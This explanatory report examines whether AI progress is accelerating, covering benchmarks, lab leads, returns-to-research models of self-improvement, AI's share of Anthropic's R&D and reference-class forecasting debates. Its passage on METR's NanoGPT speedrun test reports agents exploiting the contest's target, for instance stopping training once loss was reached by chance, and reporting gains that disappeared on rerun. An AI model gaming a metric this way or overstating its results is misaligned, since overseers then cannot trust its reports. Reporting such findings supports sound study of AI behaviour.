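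The sharpest contrast comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks from their own operations. Faisal reports that Naam estimated a time horizon, at an 80% success rate, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark scores for the same models gave estimates 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

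Naam discusses the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. In the formula for time horizons, with k equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Suppose nobody can do 15% of tasks, for instance because the instructions are wrong. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls to a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on possible tasks, four times shorter than before. This would explain only part of a gap of 33 or 41 times, and it wouldn't explain slower growth unless impossible tasks had become more common.

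The evidence suggests that AI is improving fast in many kinds of work, but it shows a break with the earlier trend mainly in math and code.

### How far ahead the leaders are

A difference in concentration would be the easiest to recognize, and so far it hasn't appeared. OpenAI's seven-week lead over Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 had nearly disappeared two months later. In Nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI overtook its rivals after it sped up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own speedup, which also suggests that leads don't last.

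Models that anyone can download aren't far behind either. In December 2026, Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These leads are short compared with the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

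When progress is faster, though, a lead of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability. With a three-month lead, a model's time horizon is about 1.35 times as long if time horizons double every seven months, and about 1.8 times as long if they double every 3.6 months. OpenAI's loss chart also includes an internal model with a lower loss than any the company had released, so public comparisons may miss part of a lead.

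### Objections to the measures

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show whether AI is speeding up, because equal steps on a capability scale may not be equal steps in ability. Stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale could make steady progress look like acceleration, or hide a real acceleration.

This objection is serious for claims of gradual acceleration, but less so for claims of a sudden break. If progress abruptly becomes twice as fast on one scale, smoothly stretching that scale changes the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the second is still twice the first. Epoch AI's two lines have such a break, but its smoothly accelerating curves do not, and they fit individual measures about as well. The objection barely affects lags between companies, because they depend on when rivals reach the same score, not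 on how far apart the scores are.

The data are also sparse. OpenAI's record contains 13 models, and Epoch AI started some of its forecasts from only four or five models. Epoch AI checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked best. The difference between reasoning models and other models usually remained, but the exact shape of the acceleration did not.

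The human timings used to calculate time horizons are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

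The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors cancel out. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend keeps its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which would distort the trend. The choice of tasks also matters. METR's January revision changed its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

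Critics also object that benchmark tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project might finish an eight-hour task much faster. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's tests. If that share stays constant, the benchmark overstates what AI can do but not how fast it improves. Naam's data are more troubling because they suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

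These doubts matter because forecasters rely heavily on this one record. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called the record "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The last objection is that researchers may pick benchmarks because models are improving on them. Grace suspected this kind of bias in the record of integer programming. Naam adds that benchmark designers prefer tasks a computer can score, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on.

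This criticism applies less to the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3, because models failed almost completely on both when researchers introduced them. But these benchmarks have a different bias, because a score that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. Pretraining loss on a fixed sample of code avoids both problems, but OpenAI had already seen the curve when it decided to publish it.

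## Does AI that does research make the past a poor guide?

An AI system that can do research could help design its own successor, which could then do even more research. This is probably the best reason to doubt that past computer science is a good guide to AI. Bubble sort, by contrast, did nothing to help anyone invent merge sort. People thought of better algorithms, and how quickly they did so depended on how many of them were working and how hard the problems were.

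Engineers have long used computers to design chips, and programmers use existing software to write better software, so Hanson's 70 years of fairly steady progress already include some feedback. But throughout that time people had the ideas and chose the experiments, and their numbers grew only as fast as companies and universities could hire.

### Is self-improvement just a bigger lump?

When Hanson proposed his citation test in 2018, a reader objected that because AI can reinforce its own progress, a small lump could become the largest ever. Hanson answered that an advance that allows more self-improvement is a larger lump, so his critics were still predicting unusually large lumps. He could then point out how rare such lumps have been.

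This is a fair answer to anyone who expects one invention to set off a runaway process ("foom"). It is less convincing if the feedback is gradual. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency ten times, each time through many small improvements, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. Every doubling contributes 10% of the total log gain, whether all ten take a decade or five years. Progress has sped up without becoming lumpier, so someone looking only for lumps would miss the speedup.

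If Hanson credited all the later doublings to whichever advance started the process, the size of an advance would include everything people later built with its help. The transistor would then account for most of the progress in computing since the 1950s, and Hanson could no longer describe that progress as many small steps.

### When feedback runs away

A simple model shows what gradual feedback could do. Let E be all the research effort so far, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. Assume that

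A = Eʳ

where r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Also assume that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, so software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per year.

To double A, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast:

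time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go as follows.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling's length compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 2 months | 4.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |

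When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. At 1.4, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 5.6 years, so the software would have to reach some limit before then. When r is below 1, feedback helps but progress still slows. At 0.7, each doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the one before with AI researchers, and 2.7 times as long with a fixed number of human researchers.

Feedback can also increase concentration without any large lump. Suppose two companies both follow the path for r = 1.4, never copy each other, and start six months apart. After the leader's first six months, its software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. By the time the leader's software has doubled in efficiency ten times, it is nearly six times as efficient as the rival's, though the lead is still six months. Hanson's argument that small steps keep companies close together therefore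 depends on copying, or on r being fairly low.

### Both sides use the same record

Estimates of r come largely from the history of ordinary software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared research effort with progress in areas including computer vision, solvers and chess engines. Its central estimates of r were about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

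Davidson and Houlden drew on this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly on a log scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. At the low end of their range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the high end it takes 0.6 times as long.

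People who expect runaway progress are therefore relying on much the same record as Hanson. They disagree with him about what happens once research effort starts to grow with the progress it produces. Their estimates of r also come from past software, so those estimates would be unreliable if past software were a poor guide to AI.

Measuring r is difficult because nobody keeps a full account of research effort. METR used an AI model to estimate the effort behind records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. For one record, the estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40, mostly spent reading and experimenting.

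The choice of starting point matters even more. METR estimates that contestants had put in about $50,000 of labor by January 2025 and $250,000 by April 2026. Training became 2.3 times faster over that period, so the fivefold increase in effort gives an r of about 0.5, which would imply a slowdown. But the contestants also used ideas from earlier research outside the contest. If that research was worth $1 million, cumulative effort rose by only 19% and r is about 4.8, which would imply a runaway.

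In the later records, each 1% improvement kept taking about the same amount of effort. If that continued indefinitely, efficiency would grow exponentially with effort, which is faster than any fixed value of r allows. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range.

### Experiments need compute

In the model, research output grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the number of data centers.

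Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows only as fast as before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to make up the difference. On Ho's best guess, methods improve tenfold a year while compute grows fivefold, so doubling the total log gain requires methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the speed of progress in methods rises with the square root of labor. Researchers would therefore have to work about 2.7², or 7.3, times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine times.

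Other people's conversions differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speedup at about fivefold, while Anthropic had estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold speedup its staff reported.

These figures also affect the threshold for runaway progress. If the speed of research rises with labor to the power a, and experimental compute stays fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/a.

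| Labor speedup needed to double overall progress | Implied value of a | Returns needed for runaway progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 7.3x | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 40x | 0.27 | 3.7 |

The values of a are only rough, because they assume that methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast in each case. With any of the three values, an r of 1.4 no longer produces a runaway. But holding experimental compute fixed may be too pessimistic. Companies keep buying chips, and better methods can reduce the compute each experiment needs. Compute may also matter less in some research than in other kinds. The two speedrun contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

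Some algorithmic improvements also yield larger gains when more compute is used, which complicates forecasting. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for 2017 to 2025 to examine what would have happened without growth in compute. With the actual growth, methods became 21,400 times more efficient. If every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, they would have become only 155 times more efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the transformer.

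On a log scale, the smaller gain is about half the larger one. If the same were true of computer vision, holding compute fixed would cut its r from 1.4 to 0.7, enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown even before allowing for experiments. Nobody has shown that this correction applies to computer vision. Forethought also points out that past returns could instead be too low as a guide. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, research at today's scale may offer far more than research at 10¹⁸ operations did.

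### What AI agents add to the speedrun

In July 2026, METR tested whether AI agents could improve the NanoGPT record without human help. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days, starting from a record set in March. It then compared their gains with the human rate of about 1% for every $2,500 spent.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported improvements, but these came from small chance variations in training time and disappeared when METR repeated the runs. The other four models did better than people on small budgets, but people became better value above $600 to $3,300, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. People would need about $3,750 to gain 1.5%, far less than the best agent spent over its full budget.

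The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best was GPT-5.5's improved data loading, which it found by timing each step of training. Other changes exploited the contest's target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model happened to reach the required loss.

These results show little self-acceleration, though they may understate it. Experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less. Earlier contestants had already used AI to find some of the easy improvements. If people need $10,000 for each 1% improvement, they overtake Opus 4.8 at a budget of $14,400 rather than $3,300. METR also tested agents working alone, while companies mostly use them alongside researchers. The two best models in the test are now several releases old.

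### Who does the research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks AI's part in its research. In September 2026, Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude now leads about a quarter of the work. According to Globaia, whose website charts AI progress, Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each on a scale from no AI to full automation. Claude "leads" when it takes a general request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result.

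Claude's share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. In August, AI either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but fully automated none of it. Claude produced the ratings, which exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time. Two staff members' ratings matched each other only 35% of the time, so the categories are somewhat subjective.

Even an accurate figure for the share of work AI does doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). If AI instead made 90% of the work ten times as fast, research would go 5.3 times as fast, and the unchanged 10% would take up more than half the remaining time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude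 could write so much of the code.

Code output is an equally indirect measure. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that this increase more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree.

### Whether Anthropic is speeding up because of AI

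METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, examined how quickly the company's models had improved. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation that used internal performance data, records of compute and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

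METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more at first. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7 times. Most of AI's contribution came from helping people rather than working alone.

The speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its rise was catching up, and the lower figure is closer to the truth. If those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, the lower figure is too low. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check which reading is better.

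Earlier software, such as the SAT solvers in Grace's record, has sped up at least as much without doing any research, so Anthropic's case differs in its cause. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

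The assessment doesn't establish whether the process will keep accelerating, because a one-off jump fits the data about as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump is harder to believe once unreleased models are included, since they raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project calculates that 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate if the new pace holds, and four to five years if the loop continues.

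Cotra argues that keeping up the new pace already requires AI to help more each month, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before. Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. This is close to the 12-fold speedup that staff report, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

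### Has computer science itself changed pace?

AI has also begun to add to the record that Hanson used. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that improved on two famous methods, one for multiplying whole numbers and one for computing the Fourier transform.

The Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how much of each frequency the signal contains. Each of the n answers depends on all n measurements, so the direct method takes about n² steps. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. Repeatedly splitting the halves in the same way brings the total to about n log n steps, as in merge sort.

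For the next six decades, researchers made this method faster in practice, but nobody improved its order of growth. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) explains that OpenAI's first algorithm needed very slightly fewer than n log n steps. On November 24, OpenAI established the minimum number of operations for linear circuits, which only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, December 2026) describes this minimum as about n√(log n). The proof assistant Lean checked the proof.

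| Measurements (n) | Direct method | 1965 method | 2026 method | Gain in 1965 | Gain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 3,200 | 100x | 3.2x |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 4.5 million | 50,000x | 4.5x |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 5.5 billion | 33 million x | 5.5x |

For a million measurements, the 2026 advance is a 4.5-fold gain, which is about 12% of the combined log gain. Spread over the 61 years since 1965, it is only about 2.5% a year. The table also ignores constant multipliers, which could cancel a gain of this size in a real program. The result greatly surprised specialists, but it is small by the measure of lumpiness used for other algorithms. No further gains of this kind are possible, because no linear circuit can do better.

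Two other major discoveries from the same weeks don't make any program faster, because they concern what computers can't do efficiently. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also released on October 6, implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The proofs, which Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a table of numbers, which is defined much like the determinant but without the minus signs.

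The rate of discovery looks higher than in the past. Sherry and Thompson's 113 families of algorithms averaged 1.44 improvements each after the first algorithm, or about 163 in all. Even if all of them came within 60 years, that would be fewer than three a year. OpenAI published two improvements of the same type in one day. It chose which results to publish, and two cases are too few to establish a new rate, but together with the proofs they are good evidence that theoretical computer science has sped up.

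These results don't yet show AI speeding up its own development. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. But AI developers also have to choose which expensive experiments to run, and they may not know for months whether they chose well. Faster theory would speed up AI development only if it led to better ways of training or running models, and none of these results does so directly.

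### From faster research to wider change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

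This claim concerns a different kind of pace from the one in the returns model. AI research could accelerate with r well above 1 while hospitals, courts and schools took years to reorganize around the results. Hanson's preferred measure, based on jobs, would then change little at first. An AI company can adapt its own research much faster, since it controls the tools, the data and the way its staff work. But it still relies on other organizations for chips, electricity and money, and if research needs ever more compute, how fast they provide these will limit how fast the research can go.

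## How should a forecaster choose among reference classes?

An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old cyclist will live to 80 could use the death rate of all 50-year-olds, all cyclists, or 50-year-old cyclists. Each gives a different answer. The narrowest group is most like the customer but has the fewest people. The *reference class problem* is that one event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one the forecaster uses. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, although many people think it affects only the view that they are frequencies. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by offering a personal estimate instead of a frequency.

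For AI, the classes that people have proposed lead to very different forecasts.

| Reference class | What its record suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | Methods double in efficiency about every two years, so a thousandfold gain takes 20 years | People did nearly all the research |
| Earlier AI booms | Excitement fades within a decade or two, without human-level AI | Very few cases |
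| Deep learning since 2012 | Methods double in efficiency about every eight months, so a thousandfold gain takes under seven years | Short record, with fast growth in compute |
| Large economic transitions | Long steady periods, then growth that is 57 to 270 times faster | Three cases, none involving computers |

The rows on computer science and deep learning both describe better methods, but the deep learning rate is three times the computer science rate. The computer science rate is Hanson's typical figure for computing, and the deep learning rate is the estimate for language models by Ho and colleagues.

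Hanson also proposed the class of economic transitions. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) quotes his figures. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Yudkowsky gives Hanson's own figure as one to two weeks.)

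The same figures barely limit the date of the next transition, which could be overdue or more than a century away. The first three eras lasted about 16, 9 and 7.5 doublings. The industrial era has had between 5 and 20 since 1730, depending on when its doubling time fell from 58 years to 15. Hanson's main candidate for the cause of the next transition is brain simulation, not ordinary AI.

### When an outside view is only an analogy

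Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a mailing list about how to choose a reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson suggested taking all the events that someone had predicted and called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson must have had a good idea of the answer when he picked that class. He asked why Hanson hadn't picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson agreed that leaving out cases because of their effect on the answer can cause bias, but he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement.

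In a 2010 post, Yudkowsky argues that an outside view works when the new case resembles the past cases about as much as they resemble one another. A student's essays meet this condition. Students who plan to finish an essay ten days early typically finish about one day early, as they did last time. If the new case is much less similar than that, the forecaster has only an analogy.

By this test, past computer science is a good reference class for some questions and a poor one for others. Ho and colleagues estimated that the methods behind language models improve by about 180% a year, which is well within the range that Sherry and Thompson found across families of algorithms. AI is therefore not an outlier in how fast its methods improve. But sorting algorithms and solvers did little to help invent their successors, and in that respect AI differs from them far more than they differ from one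 another.

The post also describes what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One commenter had dismissed the idea of self-improving AI by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared self-improving AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that expecting things to go on as before is far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that AI resembled the cases they chose. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions.

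Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that doubting a type of evidence isn't the same as ending a conversation. He described outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, where outside views use surface features that people know to be relevant and inside views use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested checking how well forecasters had done with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky's own record can be checked the same way. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that he has made dramatic, seemingly overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career.

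In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued that people should stop using the term and instead name the specific method they are using. He listed methods that people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation had tested reference classes, so he thought that reputation shouldn't extend to the other methods, though he didn't object to people using them.

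A later reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words like "truth", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's predictions. Another reader kept both terms because one group of methods involves finding patterns and the other involves examining mechanisms. Kokotajlo thought it sensible to ask people what they mean, but stood by his stronger advice. Whatever terms a forecaster uses, writing down the class and the measure before looking up the record leaves less room to pick a convenient answer.

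### Is this boom like the earlier ones?

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the current AI boom looked, from the outside, like earlier ones. Each time, people saw computers do something new and impressive and concluded that human-level AI was close. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls drawing the same conclusion after reading about AI demonstrations in 1983, and leaving graduate school to join the field. He now says such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that human-level AI probably won't arrive until 2150.

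On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, Robin Hanson listed booms in the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s, plus a burst of worry about machines in the 1820s. The early ones came before electronic computers, so they are evidence about excitement over automation rather than about AI research. The forecast depends heavily on how many booms belong in the class. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2), which is 14% after five failed booms, 25% after two and 33% after one. Hanson reasoned similarly that after five failures the chance might be at most one in five, which could still be high enough to take seriously.

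Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined these booms for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978.

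But Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate how optimistic the field was. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. When Simon made his famous forecast that machines could do any human work within 20 years, he also gave a long list of jobs he expected people to keep, because machines would have less of an advantage in them.

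A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion at the time. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. So more than half expected it by 2022, which was too early, but a large minority did not.

The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, rather than human-level AI. Companies were buying these systems, and one saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Senior researchers had learned from the earlier disappointment, and at a 1984 meeting they warned of a coming "AI winter". By his account, there was only one earlier boom in which many experts expected human-level AI soon,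 and one failure is weak evidence that such expectations always fail.

His study also counts against relying on the outside view alone. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the methods AI researchers were using, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Researchers mostly ignored him. Forecasters at the time had no earlier AI booms to learn from, so the useful warning came from examining how the programs worked. Muehlhauser says he can't be sure he would have found Dreyfus convincing then.

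### Investment beside earlier booms

After the AI Impacts interview, a reader asked Hanson how far the share of world output going into AI research would have to exceed the share in any previous boom before he stopped using those booms as a comparison. Hanson named no threshold but wanted to see the ratio for each earlier boom. He said an unusually high ratio would be relevant but wouldn't make those booms irrelevant.

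Rough figures suggest that spending on AI is unusually high relative to world output. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. If "billions" meant $2–5 billion, the industry was 0.01–0.03% of a world output of about $19 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI data centers. That is about 0.35% of a world output of some $115 trillion, or 13 to 33 times the 1988 share. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is the size of an industry and the second is investment by four companies with many other businesses. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if the figures were considerably wrong.

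Today's heavy spending on AI weakens the comparison with earlier booms most if progress depends on compute, because those booms would then show only what researchers could do with very little compute. But heavy spending doesn't guarantee success, and investors may be as mistaken as the scientists of the 1960s were.

In 2022, Hanson thought share prices were evidence against a historic change, because the dot-com boom of the 1990s had moved the value of technology companies more than AI had. He also thought the AI boom was near its end, or at least past its peak, though the record of earlier booms gave him no way to tell whether it had peaked or only paused. ChatGPT came out that November and set off a much larger wave of investment.

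### Scoring forecasts that used past rates

Hanson made a more precise forecast on the same podcast. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3, an early large language model, would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil expected OpenAI alone to earn about $12 billion that year. By that estimate, Hanson was wrong by more than a factor of ten, with most of the decade left. He had chosen revenue because he considered it the most direct sign that a new technology was about to matter. But $12 billion is only about 0.01% of world output, so the result is weak evidence about when machines will earn as much as people.

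Erdil had also begun with an outside view. Before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that the economy would take 200 years to reach 30% annual growth. In 2023, he expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 40 years away, and by 2025 he expected it to be about 30 years away. He had been too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue and progress in mathematics. His colleague Matthew Barnett asked why he didn't "update all the way" if every revision shortened his forecast. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so anyone who can predict their next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias.

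Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, then estimated when developers could afford it. In the version explained in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), training a human-level model takes H × 10³⁰ operations, where H depends on the delay between an action and feedback on whether it worked. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits the report with predicting the current boom, but considers its central forecast, the 2050s, no longer plausible. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts that forecast about 20 years too late.

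The low figure for algorithmic progress was a major reason. Cotra assumed better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The one available study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had found a halving every 16 months for image recognition, and Cotra rounded the rate down. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of eight months for language models. To see the effect, suppose human-level AI needs the equivalent of 10¹⁰ times GPT-3's compute, and actual compute doubles every year.

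| Time for methods to halve the compute needed | Years needed | Arrival if we start in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 24 | 2044 |
| 16 months | 19 | 2039 |
| 8 months | 13 | 2033 |

The error matters less when compute grows faster. If compute grew fivefold a year, the gap between the dates implied by the slowest and fastest rates would shrink from ten years to less than four. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* found that disagreement about the growth of spending on compute affected the date more than disagreement about any other input it could compare.

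If the compute needed halves every 30 months, efficiency improves by about 32% a year, slightly slower than Hanson's typical 41% for computing. A forecaster who had taken this input from past computer science would have made nearly the same mistake. The result counts against using that rate for recent language models, but it doesn't show that forecasting from past rates fails in general, since a better estimate of the same quantity would have removed much of the error. Because human-level AI hasn't arrived, Alexander is comparing the report's date with what forecasters expect now, and the date may still turn out to be right.

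Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly AI would change the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one, which would give people time to see the change coming. Yudkowsky thought a system could contain most of the ideas behind a powerful AI and still have almost none of its effects. He pointed out that AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in computer Go.

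They also estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by at least 2 to 1, because he gave the outcome at least twice the probability. This evidence is modest, because both men thought the outcome unlikely. The evidence also concerns the pace of progress in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. A steady but fast trend could have produced the same outcome, so the result doesn't show whether AI advances in large jumps.

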